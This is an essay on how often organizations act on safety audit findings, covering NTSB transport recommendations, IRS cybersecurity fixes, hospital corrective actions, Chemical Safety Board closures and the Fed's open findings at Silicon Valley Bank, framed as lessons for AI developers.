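# Do organizations fix what safety audits find, and what that implies for AI developers

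## What it means for a finding to be fixed

People conduct safety audits to find out what could go wrong in an organization's work, or why something already did. Examples include plane crash investigations, bank examinations, engineers' inspections of garment factories, and tests in which a company pays hackers to break into its own systems. Developers of advanced AI models now undergo several kinds of audit, including tests by outsiders before a model's release. All of these audits produce lists of problems, but organizations in some industries have a poor record of fixing them.

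The vocabulary differs from field to field, but the steps are much the same. A *finding* is a problem that someone has established. A *recommendation* is an action proposed to a named recipient. *Acceptance* is the recipient's agreement to act, before anything has changed. *Corrective action* is whatever the recipient then does about the problem, whether or not it matches the recommendation, and a *corrective action plan* lists such actions with an owner and a due date for each. *Verification* is a check by someone other than the person who made the fix that it exists and works. *Closure* is the decision that the finding needs no more follow-up. An organization can close a finding without fixing it, for instance because it has decided to tolerate the risk. Some systems also have *escalation*, a set step to a higher authority or a heavier penalty when a finding stays open.

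### Who does the finding

After a plane crashes or a bridge collapses, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why and sends recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident, but it cannot make them comply.

Government inspectors check what they see against a rule, usually before any harm has occurred, and they tend to have some enforcement power. The Federal Highway Administration, for example, scores every US state's bridge-inspection programme each year on 23 measures. A state that fails a measure must write a corrective action plan. If it doesn't produce an acceptable plan and carry it out, the agency can impose penalties, such as restricting part of the state's federal road money until it corrects the problem.

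A paid auditor works under contract, often for the organization it examines, and its only leverage comes from that contract or from the readers of its report. It may also want the client to hire it again. Inspectors general do similar work in government. They audit an agency and publish the results but generally cannot order it to make changes.

Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an adversary would. A red team's finding comes with a demonstration, so the developer can run the same attack again after the repair. This is an advantage, but a system that blocks one attack may still fail against a similar one. AI developers use both their own staff and *external assessors* for red-teaming. External assessors are people or organizations outside the developer who test its models or review its safety work.

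### The legs of the Fern Hollow Bridge

The Fern Hollow Bridge carried a four-lane avenue over a park in Pittsburgh on four slanted steel legs. Contractors inspected it for the city, and their findings between 2005 and 2021 included clogged drains, water running down the legs, and steel that was rusting, in some places all the way through.

In report after report, the inspectors recommended that the city repair or reinforce the legs. Pennsylvania gives each bridge repair a priority code from 0 (respond within seven days) to 5 (whenever the maintenance schedule allows). The leg repair got a 2, which gave the city 24 months.

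The city's closest response was a rehabilitation project it had commissioned in 2007. The plan included new cross-bracing between the bridge's legs and a rust-inhibiting coating on their lower parts. By April 2009, the bridge had new downspouts and one crack was gone. The bridge got temporary steel cables instead of the new bracing. The public works department postponed the coating, citing the weather, and investigators later found no evidence that it was ever applied.

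Nobody escalated the unfinished repairs. The state transport department's repair-tracking system produced reports only on items coded 0 and 1. The department's assistant chief bridge engineer told the investigators that items coded 2 to 5 "fall off of any type of report". The city did complete the urgent items, including correcting the weight-limit signs and removing a corroded light pole.

On January 28, 2022, the bridge dropped about 100 feet into the park with a bus and four other vehicles on it. Two people were seriously injured and nobody died. The NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* gives the probable cause as corrosion that resulted from the city's failure to act on repeated recommendations. Inspectors had also measured the rust badly and rated the bridge too highly, and a correct rating would have brought closer monitoring and perhaps closure. But the NTSB doubted that more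 accurate measurements would have changed the city's response, since the city had not repaired the holes that inspectors did document. In the year from August 2022, local spending on bridge inspection and repair came to $1.27 million, more than in 2018 through 2021 combined.

Later in the same investigation, in May 2023, the NTSB asked the Federal Highway Administration to develop a process for following up inspection findings on bridges made of this type of steel. That July the agency sent a memorandum telling bridge owners to finish the outstanding work on the worst ones by December 2024. The NTSB closed its recommendation as "acceptable action" in February 2024, ten months before the repairs were due. The closure was correct, because the recommendation had asked for a process and the process existed. But this means that a count of closed recommendations doesn't show how many bridges were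 repaired.

### Four questions inside one rate

A "fix rate" may measure whether the recipient agreed with a finding, whether it acted, whether it acted in time, or whether the action removed the hazard. The US tax authority, the IRS, is a good test case because its inspector general, TIGTA, has repeatedly gone back to check computer-security fixes that the IRS had marked as finished.

TIGTA's *Controls Continue to Need Improvement to Ensure That All Planned Corrective Actions* (2018) reviews 82 cybersecurity recommendations from fiscal years 2012 to 2016. The IRS had agreed fully with 77 of them (94 percent) and partly with the other five. But when TIGTA examined 23 corrective actions that the IRS had recorded as complete, it judged only 13 (57 percent) fully implemented, nine partly implemented, and one not implemented at all.

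TIGTA had found this problem before. *Improved Controls Are Needed to Ensure That All Planned Corrective Actions* (2013) reported that 8 of 19 actions the IRS had recorded as finished were only partly finished, and TIGTA recommended that the IRS audit its own closures. The IRS set up regular reviews and stated that it had implemented the recommendation. Its reviewers checked whether the documents supported closure, but IRS policy did not require them to check whether the fix was fully in place. The IRS had therefore reported this recommendation as implemented when it had only partly addressed the problem.

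Establishing whether an action removes the hazard is harder, and fewer auditors try. TIGTA's *Some Corrective Actions to Address Reported Information Technology Weaknesses Were Not Adequately* (2024) reviewed 20 of the 270 actions that the IRS's technology department had closed in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. The IRS had fully carried out 19. Of those, 16 were effective, two could not be tested because the systems were changing, and one had been done as promised without solving the problem. In that case, the IRS had agreed to assess and document the risk of running outdated software, and it wrote the policies and built an internal website for this. But in March 2024 the auditors counted 939 outdated software items on the network, and the IRS could produce risk documents for three of them.

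The twentieth action was late as well as ineffective. The IRS had closed it in November 2020 based on an updated procedure and a desk guide. Scans from 2023 showed that 14 of 23 items (the published version redacts what they were) had passed the 60-day limit for repair. The new completion date was October 2025.

TIGTA chose the 2018 and 2024 samples by judgement rather than at random, so neither result can be generalized to all IRS closures. The rise from 13 of 23 to 19 of 20 is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

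Hospitals sometimes judge for themselves whether the actions they took after an incident worked. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident Investigations* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 articles on how hospitals investigate incidents. In one of them, local managers rated 277 completed actions and said that 84 percent had made things "better" or "much better" and none had made them worse. None of the 11 articles had comprehensive data on whether the incidents recurred.

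### A register of 100 findings

An invented example shows how much a rate can depend on the question and the denominator. Suppose an inspector has given a company 100 findings over two years, each with one recommendation. The company accepts 95 of the recommendations. It has closed 60 findings, 50 as fixed and ten because it decided to accept the risk. The other 40 remain open. The inspector checks the 50 reported fixes and confirms 35. Of the other 15, ten are half done and five don't exist.

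Seventy of the 100 findings are more than a year old. The company counts 44 of these as fixed and the inspector 32.

| Denominator | Fixed, according to the company | Fixed, according to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 findings | 50 (50%) | 35 (35%) |
| The 60 closed findings | 50 (83%) | 35 (58%) |
| The 70 findings more than a year old | 44 (63%) | 32 (46%) |

Every figure in the table is a valid *implementation rate*, the share of a stated set of recommendations that the recipient has carried out by a stated date. The inspector's 35 percent becomes 45 if she gives credit for half-done repairs, and it falls if she applies a stricter standard. Suppose that 21 of the 35 confirmed fixes met their due dates, that the hazard was gone in 28 when she retested, and that 16 passed both tests. The company could still advertise its acceptance rate of 95 percent, although it had removed only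 16 hazards on schedule.

Each denominator has its own bias. Counting only closed findings makes the company look better than it is, because difficult findings stay open and are left out. Counting all findings makes it look worse whenever an inspector adds new ones. If a company has fixed 35 of 100 findings and the inspector adds 50 more, its rate falls from 35 to 23 percent, even though its work hasn't got worse. Counting only older findings is the fairest way to compare recipients, because each has had a similar amount of time to fix them, but the result is always out of date. All three methods also count findings equally regardless of severity, so a rusted bridge leg counts the same as a missing sign.

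Real institutions produce the same spread. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published two figures of 77 percent in 2026 that measure different things. The first, which NASA Watch's *Government Accountability Office* (2026) quotes from a letter to NASA, is the share of recommendations from five years earlier that agencies across the government had implemented. The second, in GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026), is the share of 2,148 proposals on wasteful duplication since 2011 that Congress and agencies had "fully or partially addressed". The share fully addressed is 72 percent. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* (2026) gives rates of 84 percent for more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010 and "over half" for 484 recommendations on the COVID-19 pandemic. Comparing the NTSB's well-known 82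 percent with these figures requires knowing which recommendations and years it covers and whether it counts partial fixes.

### Strong and weak fixes

Even a verified fix may be a poor one. Safety engineers rank fixes by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. They rank removing a hazard or redesigning equipment to make an error impossible above retraining staff or rewriting a policy, because a tired person can still make the same mistake after retraining or a policy change.

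Hospitals use a three-level version of this ranking that originated at the patient-safety centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* illustrates it with a woman who goes home from hospital without her doctor learning of her chest X-ray result. A year later she has advanced lung cancer. A weaker action would be to update the policy on communicating test results. An intermediate one would be to give every X-ray patient a standard explanation and a written contact. A stronger one would be to have the discharge papers flag such results automatically and require the doctor to acknowledge them. The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* accept weaker actions as stopgaps and as a way to set expectations, but consider them unlikely to be enough alone.

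*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) applied the scale to every root-cause analysis of the most serious hospital incidents in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. A root-cause analysis is an internal investigation meant to find what made the immediate error possible. The 227 analyses came from 36 health services and contained 1,137 recommendations. Of these, 8 percent were strong, 44 percent medium and 48 percent weak. In 72 percent of the analyses, no recommendation was strong.

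Newer results are similar. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 investigations from 2022 and 2023 across three Australian states and rated 6 percent of the recommendation content strong, 51 percent medium and 43 percent weak. The slight shift from weak to medium gives little reason for encouragement, because the states differ and so does the unit of counting, since one recommendation could receive several ratings. The boundary between weak and medium is also unclear. The largest group, 250 of 1,314 ratings, was the review or improvement of existing policies, which counted as medium, while the X-ray example classes a policy update as weak. Moving that whole group down a level would raise the weak share to 62 percent and leave the strong share unchanged.

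Coders rate a recommendation's strength from its wording, so a "strong" rating is a prediction that the fix will work and last. Neither Australian study measured whether harm to patients fell. The prediction is plausible, but a well-run training course could prevent more harm than a badly designed alarm.

*From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) studied England's national patient-safety investigator, which cannot compel organizations to follow its recommendations. Of the 39 recommendations in its reports from 2021 and 2022, 36 were weak, three were intermediate and none were strong. Some of this weakness may be appropriate, since a national body can set a policy and leave hospitals to do the engineering. But investigators also described softening their recommendations after recipients called them unachievable. An investigator who wants a high acceptance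 rate can therefore get one by recommending weaker fixes.

Completion rates also favor weak actions. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* (2024) followed 148 corrective actions at one US teaching hospital, 135 of which had a clear strength rating. Staff completed 97.6 percent of the weak actions, 80.6 percent of the intermediate ones and 73.3 percent of the strong ones, though the last figure is uncertain because only 15 actions were rated strong. Overall, the hospital completed about 90 percent of its rated actions, but only 11 of the 122 completed actions were strong.

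## Transport accident investigators who can only recommend

The NTSB cannot order repairs, but it keeps a public record of how recipients have responded to its recommendations since 1967. Some people want a similar body for AI accidents, and the NTSB's record gives an idea of how much such a body could get fixed.

### From recommendation to closure

The NTSB addresses each recommendation to whoever it thinks can best act on it, such as a federal agency, an aircraft manufacturer, a railroad or a trade association. Section 1135 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires one of these recipients, the Secretary of Transportation, to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. The Secretary's department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the federal railroad and highway agencies. The reply must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of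 the recommendation, with a proposed timetable for anything it will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it won't. The NTSB must put the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. Every year the Secretary must also tell Congress which recommendations about airlines the department has refused or not yet finished, and explain any deadline it has missed.

The section sets no penalty for refusing a recommendation or missing the timetable. Under this law, everyone else can choose whether to reply at all. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asks all recipients to reply in writing within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent.

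NTSB staff assess each reply, and the members of the Board, whom the president appoints, vote on a status. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Database* defines more than a dozen status codes, which fall into these groups:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, awaiting response | The NTSB has issued the recommendation and has had no reply |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans something that would satisfy the recommendation |
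| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or is too slow, and the NTSB wants it to reconsider |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient reports that it has done what the NTSB recommended, more than that, or something else that meets the same goal |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient has refused or never replied, and the NTSB has given up |
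| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient has convinced the Board that the recommendation was mistaken, unnecessary or sent to the wrong place |
| Closed, no longer applicable | Events have overtaken the recommendation, for instance because the company has gone out of business |
| Closed, superseded | The NTSB has replaced the recommendation with a newer one |

These codes distinguish between agreeing to a recommendation and carrying it out. A recipient that promises to act gets an "acceptable response", but the recommendation stays open until the recipient reports that it has finished. The database also keeps refusals on record.

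Verification is weaker, because the NTSB's definition lets a recommendation close as acceptable when the recipient's response "indicates" that the action is complete, and doesn't require an inspector to check. This matters less when the action is a published document. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard, because a missing lock ring had let part of the tail control come unscrewed. The manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics repair or take apart that part. The NTSB closed the recommendation for this change and two related ones in April 2026, according to its *Safety Recommendations* page. Anyone can check that the manual has changed, but the closure doesn't depend on whether mechanics follow it.

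Since 2024 the NTSB has also had to explain to Congress why it closes recommendations when it finds the response from the Transportation Department or the Coast Guard unacceptable. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists seven such recommendations, six to the FAA and one to the Coast Guard, with both sides' arguments. In one case the NTSB had asked the FAA to remind its inspectors of the risks when an airline goes through a merger, a bankruptcy or heavy staff turnover. The FAA replied that it had covered the accident in a daily broadcast to employees, and it considered its work complete. But it had sent the broadcast before the NTSB made the recommendation, and the broadcast didn't mention organizational change. The NTSB disagreed that the work was complete, but closed the recommendation because the FAA planned nothing more.

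### What the 82 percent covers

According to the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, the agency has issued over 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82 percent of them as acceptable. There were 1,143 still open on September 30, 2025, including 454 on highways and 300 on aviation. The NTSB's annual report to Congress also gives 82 percent, but as a share of the "over 13,000" recommendations that the agency has closed. If that is the right denominator, recipients have carried out a smaller share of all recommendations, between 68 and 76 percent depending on the exact number closed.

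On either reading, we can learn very little from the figure about how recipients are behaving now, because it hardly ever changes. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives 80.5 percent for 1988, 82.2 percent for 2008, and never more than 82.5 percent in between. (The NTSB called this an acceptance rate, though it now describes the 82 percent as completed action.) AIN's *NTSB* (2007) also gave the share implemented as 82 percent, when open recommendations fell below 1,000 for the first time since 1975.

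A complete collapse in cooperation with the NTSB would take years to show in the lifetime rate of acceptably closed recommendations, because each year's closures are a small share of the total. Suppose the NTSB has closed exactly 13,000 recommendations, 10,660 of them (82 percent) acceptably. It closes around 125 in a year like 2025. If recipients had refused all of those, the lifetime rate would have fallen only to 81.2 percent.

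Figures for a single year are more informative, but the NTSB has published two sets for 2025. Both show that it issued 131 recommendations, 14 of them urgent. The NTSB's website, updated in August 2026, lists 67 recommendations closed as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, while the annual report lists 113 and 12. Both sources describe the same counting rule, so the rule doesn't explain the gap. The rates of acceptable closure are close, at 88 percent on the website and 90 percent in the annual report.

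Both rates are flattering, because a disputed recommendation doesn't count against them until the NTSB closes it as unacceptable. At the end of 2025, the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations for which the NTSB had judged their response unacceptable. During the year, the NTSB closed 36 recommendations to them as acceptable and seven as unacceptable. If it had also closed a quarter of the 197 as unacceptable, the acceptable share would have dropped from 84 percent to below 40. Counting only recommendations that are several years old, as GAO does for federal agencies, would avoid this problem.

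The NTSB's figures understate its influence in one way, because organizations often fix things during an investigation, before the NTSB has recommended anything. The agency counts these "safety actions" separately and recorded 356 in 2025. After a light rail train hit the barrier at the end of the line in Norristown, Pennsylvania, that May, the transit agency cut the approach speed at end-of-line stations from 15 mph to 5 and installed devices that trigger the emergency brake. An automatic brake is a stronger fix than many formal recommendations produce.

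### Recommendations to the aviation regulator

The FAA has a worse record than the overall rate suggests. In 2025 the Board closed nine recommendations to the FAA with an acceptable response and six with an unacceptable one. Another 60 were still open with an unacceptable response at the end of the year.

Fifteen closures are too few to judge by. *Up in the Air* (Featherston, Sterman and colleagues), an investigation by the news service InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center at Indiana University, found 1,396 recommendations to the FAA in the NTSB's database going back to 2000. The NTSB had closed nearly 25 percent of them as unacceptable or superseded them with a new recommendation after a later crash. Another 187 were still open, about a third of them with an unacceptable response, and 15 had been open for more than ten years. The FAA had carried out the remaining 60 percent or so, or the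 NTSB had dropped them for some neutral reason. Counting superseded recommendations with refusals is harsh, since the NTSB sometimes replaces a recommendation just to improve it, but the FAA had not finished the superseded ones when the next crash happened.

Cost seems to be the main reason for refusals. Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told the reporters that the NTSB can recommend whatever it likes, whereas the FAA has to send any rule it proposes through the White House budget office with a cost-benefit analysis. Featherston and colleagues searched the correspondence on recommendations with unacceptable responses and found references to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29 and the word "cost" in 90.

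In 2016, for example, the NTSB recommended that all charter and commuter aircraft carry flight data recorders and that their operators monitor the data. It has repeated the recommendation five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight others in a 2020 helicopter crash. A recorder doesn't stop a crash by itself, so not all 19 deaths should be attributed to the delay, but operators can use the data to spot unsafe flying early.

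### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The helicopter was using Route 4, a published helicopter route that ran beneath the landing path to one of the airport's runways. The route and the landing path were as little as 75 feet apart vertically, according to the trade publication The Air Current (2026).

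People who worked at the airport already knew about the danger. An airliner had come within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abort its landing. The incident led to a working group on helicopter traffic, which recommended moving or eliminating Route 4. The FAA did neither, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026) recounts. In May 2023 staff at the regional radar centre proposed reducing arrivals, but the proposal never reached the managers who could have approved it. The FAA also had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and planes near the airport. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB faulted the FAA for not analysing the data properly or acting in time.

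So the problem was on record inside the FAA before anyone died. But the 90-day rule covers only NTSB recommendations, so it did not require the FAA to answer its own controllers, explain a refusal to them or publish anything.

After the crash, the FAA moved quickly. On March 7, 2025, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations, to close a stretch of Route 4 and to keep helicopters away when planes were using two of the runways. In its annual report, the NTSB credits the Transportation Secretary with acting on them immediately. The FAA closed that stretch of the route, and in January 2026 it made the runway restriction a formal rule. The working group had asked for roughly the same changes before the collision but got them only afterward. Closing part of a helicopter route is also cheap and affects few people.

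On January 27, 2026, the Board approved 50 more recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. The most contested concerns ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots the aircraft around them. It receives position broadcasts from ADS-B Out, which aircraft near busy airports must already carry, but the FAA doesn't require ADS-B In itself. The helicopter wasn't broadcasting with ADS-B Out that night, but it was transmitting with another kind of transponder. In a simulation the NTSB (2026) described in February, an ADS-B In system with audible alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds.

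The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told the January meeting that the agency had recommended requiring ADS-B In 17 times since 2006. The FAA's response to one of these recommendations shows how little a duty to reply can accomplish. In 2021, after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska, the NTSB asked the FAA to require the system on charter and commuter aircraft. The FAA agreed that the system improved safety but preferred to encourage operators to install it voluntarily. In 2022 the NTSB said this wasn't enough. The FAA took almost a year and a half to answer that it would "not pursue any additional ADS-B requirements at this time", and repeated this in 2024.

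The FAA's response to the new recommendations appeared on May 18, 2026, the last day of the 90-day window. A spokesperson told The Air Current that the agency had fully addressed seven of the 33 and planned to do the same for more than half by the end of 2027. (The FAA first said the end of 2026, and corrected this after the article came out.) By the FAA's own assessment, it had therefore addressed 21 percent in less than four months. For many of the others, it wrote only that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" them, and it promised an update by May 31, 2027. It agreed to start writing a rule on ADS-B In, but added that legislation could change the timing or the approach. The Army agreed with seven of the eight recommendations it received, or at least with their intent.

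In July, NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy wrote that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps behind the crash, though she praised Congress for its work so far (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

By then the dispute had largely moved to Congress, where each chamber had its own bill. In February the NTSB had told two House committees that it couldn't support the House bill as introduced, because the bill left out many of its recommendations, including the ADS-B In requirement. The NTSB published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its recommendations. The House later passed a version meant to address all 50 recommendations.

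On December 7, 2026, committee leaders from both chambers of Congress announced a compromise bill. They expected to attach it to a large year-end package, but neither chamber had yet voted on it (Associated Press, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026). The bill would make ADS-B In mandatory in 2031 (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026), 25 years after the first of the NTSB's 17 recommendations.

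According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), the bill would narrow the exemption that let military aircraft fly near the airport without broadcasting their position, and it also includes some follow-up. GAO would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change, and the Transportation Department's inspector general would audit the FAA's oversight.

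### Positive train control

Positive train control was delayed even longer than ADS-B In. The system automatically slows or stops a train when the engineer misses a signal or goes too fast. The NTSB dates its campaign for this kind of protection to August 1969, when two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, and killed four people.

For the next 39 years, no law required railroads to install positive train control across the network. The railroads objected to the cost and, for much of that time, rightly objected that the technology was immature. In September 2008, a commuter train engineer in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, ran a red signal while texting and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The following month, a law gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

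The railroads weren't ready in time. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after taking a curve at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight people. The system wasn't yet working on that stretch of track. That October, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed extensions to the end of 2020. The Department of Transportation noted in its reply that the NTSB's priorities for 2016 still included the "completion of rail safety initiatives". Railroads finally had the system running on all the required track in December 2020, 51 years after the Darien crash.

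Even though the law required it, the fix was finished five years late. But it was finished within 12 years of the law, whereas the previous 39 years of recommendations hadn't even produced a requirement. Some of that difference is probably because cheaper satellite positioning and digital radio had made the system more practical by 2008.

### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) does for chemical plants roughly what the NTSB does for transport. It investigates explosions and toxic releases but can only recommend changes. In mid-2026 the counter on the CSB's *News Release Sign Up* page showed 1,047 recommendations, with 927 closed and 120 open. By late November the CSB had issued 14 more and closed five more.

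The CSB's 89 percent closure rate isn't directly comparable to the NTSB's 82 percent because it includes every kind of closure, and one of the categories in the CSB's *Recommendation Statuses* is "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received". The CSB's older *Recommendations Statistics*, from January 2017, separates the closures by outcome. The board had then issued 788 recommendations and closed 599, or 76 percent. It had closed 523, or 66 percent of all those issued, because the recipient had taken acceptable action. It had closed another 23 after the recipient refused or did not respond, and the other 53 because they no longer applied or the board had reconsidered or replaced them.

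The CSB checks on recommendations after closing them, which is rare among investigators. It started doing so after the EPA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Track Adherence* (2007) criticized it for not following up. According to the CSB's *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022), it now checks every five years whether recipients of major closed recommendations are still doing what they agreed to do. It usually does this by survey, so it mostly has to rely on what recipients report. Still, a plant can drop a procedure after its recommendation is closed, and a system that stops tracking at closure would not detect the change.

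### Is publicity enough?

Investigators arguably don't need the power to compel action, because a credible public finding will embarrass the recipient into acting. In August 2025, the CSB publicly criticized Didion Milling, whose corn mill in Wisconsin exploded in 2017, for not acting on any of the nine recommendations it had sent the company. Chemical Facility Security News (2025) reported that by early September the board had upgraded all nine to "acceptable response", because Didion had written that it had carried out the recommendations or intended to. That was a fast result, though the upgrades cover promises as well as finished work.

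The NTSB's record also shows that publicity can fail to get recommendations adopted. Its 17 recommendations on ADS-B In were public, and so were the FAA's refusals. The same was true of its recommendations on flight data recorders.

Recipients acted quickly when no one else had to spend much, as when the FAA closed part of Route 4 and the seaplane's manufacturer rewrote its manual. The long delays mostly involve equipment that a regulator would have to force thousands of people to buy. The price per aircraft can be modest, with the Eno Center for Transportation putting an ADS-B In receiver and display at around $1,500 to $3,000. But the FAA has to justify the total and deal with the owners' objections, and a critical letter from the NTSB makes neither easier. This pattern comes from a handful of well-known cases, so it is only suggestive. Someone could test it by estimating the cost of each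 recommendation in the NTSB's database and comparing how long the cheap and expensive ones took.

Even where recipients do act, it is also hard to say how much of the effect comes from publicity. The FAA is legally required to reply to the NTSB's recommendations, and the NTSB formally judges the reply. The recommendations also often follow recent deaths, with members of Congress angry about them. The 82 percent reflects all of these pressures together, so a body that only published its findings should expect to do worse.

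There are good reasons to let the NTSB recommend whatever its investigators think would prevent the next accident and leave the decision to someone else. If its recommendations were binding, the NTSB would probably have to do the cost-benefit analysis itself, and it might start recommending less. Recipients are also sometimes right to refuse, which is why the "reconsidered" status exists.

Nothing in the NTSB's process forces that decision. A recommendation can stay classified as "open, unacceptable response" for ten years without automatically going to anyone with more authority than the agency that refused it. Congress can step in, but for positive train control and ADS-B In, lawmakers got close to a mandate only after crashes that each killed dozens of people.

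## Bank examiners and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Unlike the NTSB, US bank examiners can back up a finding with a legal order. But their findings are secret, so outsiders normally can't see what the examiners told a bank to fix or whether the bank fixed it.

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). They examine most banks every 12 to 18 months and work at the largest ones year-round.

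### From finding to order

The Fed issues two kinds of finding. A *matter requiring attention* (MRA) is a serious problem that the bank can fix in the normal course of business, within a stated time. A *matter requiring immediate attention* (MRIA) is a problem that the bank's board must deal with straight away.

Examiners also grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), both overall and on six components, including liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it. Examiners can lower a bank's grades if the problems they find are bad enough or the bank is slow to fix them. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (March 2024), an overall grade of 3 from the Fed generally leads to an informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding in which the bank commits to specific fixes. A 4 or 5 generally leads to a formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order or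 a fine.

Escalation is close to automatic in only one case. When a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, falls below set levels, the law requires regulators to impose increasingly severe restrictions. For most other problems, examiners and their managers decide when to escalate.

A second GAO report from November 2024, also titled *Bank Supervision*, analysed all 6,775 findings that the OCC issued to banks from January 2018 to May 2023. GAO estimated that 72 percent closed within two years, another 16 percent closed within four, and 12 percent stayed open longer. OCC examiners close findings themselves, after checking that the fix works and will last. The OCC's 72 percent is therefore a more demanding measure than the NTSB's 82 percent, which relies mostly on what recipients report.

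Outsiders can't calculate a rate like this for any particular bank because findings and grades are *confidential supervisory information*. In *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Michelle Bowman (2026), the Fed's current vice chair for supervision, explains that bank employees who disclose this information without permission can face criminal penalties. She considers the category too broad and wants to narrow it, partly so that banks can warn each other about fraud.

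Examiners have good reason to keep some findings secret, because a published warning that a bank could run short of cash might make its customers rush to withdraw their money. But secrecy removes the public pressure that the NTSB depends on. A compromise is to publish a finding only if the recipient misses a deadline for fixing it, as the US does with some findings about audit firms.

### Thirty-one open findings

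Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled from 2019 to 2021, while median growth at 19 banks of similar size was 33 percent. It invested heavily in long-term bonds, and a large share of its deposits exceeded the FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to draw down their deposits. In March 2023 customers tried to withdraw more than the bank could raise, and California's regulator closed it on March 10.

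The Fed was the bank's main federal supervisor. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the Fed's own work, which it published seven weeks after the failure. The Fed released more than two dozen confidential documents with the review, according to the credit-union trade group CCUL.

The Federal Reserve review lists 31 findings that were open when the bank closed (19 MRAs and 12 MRIAs), not counting four about consumer protection. Fed officials told GAO that the bank had three times as many findings as the average bank in the Fed's programme for large institutions.

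The Fed had issued 54 findings since 2019 and judged that the bank had fixed 23 of them, or 43 percent. Sixteen of the 31 still open were less than ten months old, so an open finding was not necessarily a warning the bank had ignored.

Six of the open findings concerned liquidity and one concerned interest-rate risk. The review gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 3, 2021 | The Fed grades the bank 2 overall and 1 ("strong") for liquidity |
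| November 2, 2021 | The Fed issues two MRIAs and four MRAs on liquidity |
| May 31, 2022 | The Fed issues three MRIAs, on the bank's board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 17, 2022 | The Fed lowers the overall grade to 3 and the liquidity grade to 2 ("satisfactory") |
| November 15, 2022 | The Fed issues an MRA on how the bank models interest-rate risk |
| March 10, 2023 | The bank closes, with a memorandum of understanding still in draft |

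The two liquidity MRIAs concerned the bank's project to improve its liquidity management and the weak oversight of liquidity by its risk and audit staff. The four MRAs covered its plan for raising cash in an emergency, how it classified deposits, the design of its stress tests, and its limits on liquidity risk.

These warnings were relevant, and they came 16 months before the bank ran out of cash. But OCC findings generally take 12 to 18 months to close, so findings left open for 16 months would not have looked unusual. The examination covered how the bank managed its liquidity but not how much it had. The following August, with all six findings still open, the Fed rated the bank's liquidity satisfactory.

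### Risks that never became findings

According to the Fed's review, the examiners also "did not fully appreciate" the risks of the bank's concentrated deposit base or its investment strategy. None of the 31 findings, as listed in the review, names either problem directly. The closest are a finding on deposit types and, for the investment strategy, one on interest-rate models that the Fed issued less than four months before the bank failed. Examiners graded the bank 2 for sensitivity to market risk, which includes interest-rate risk, in every examination from 2017 on.

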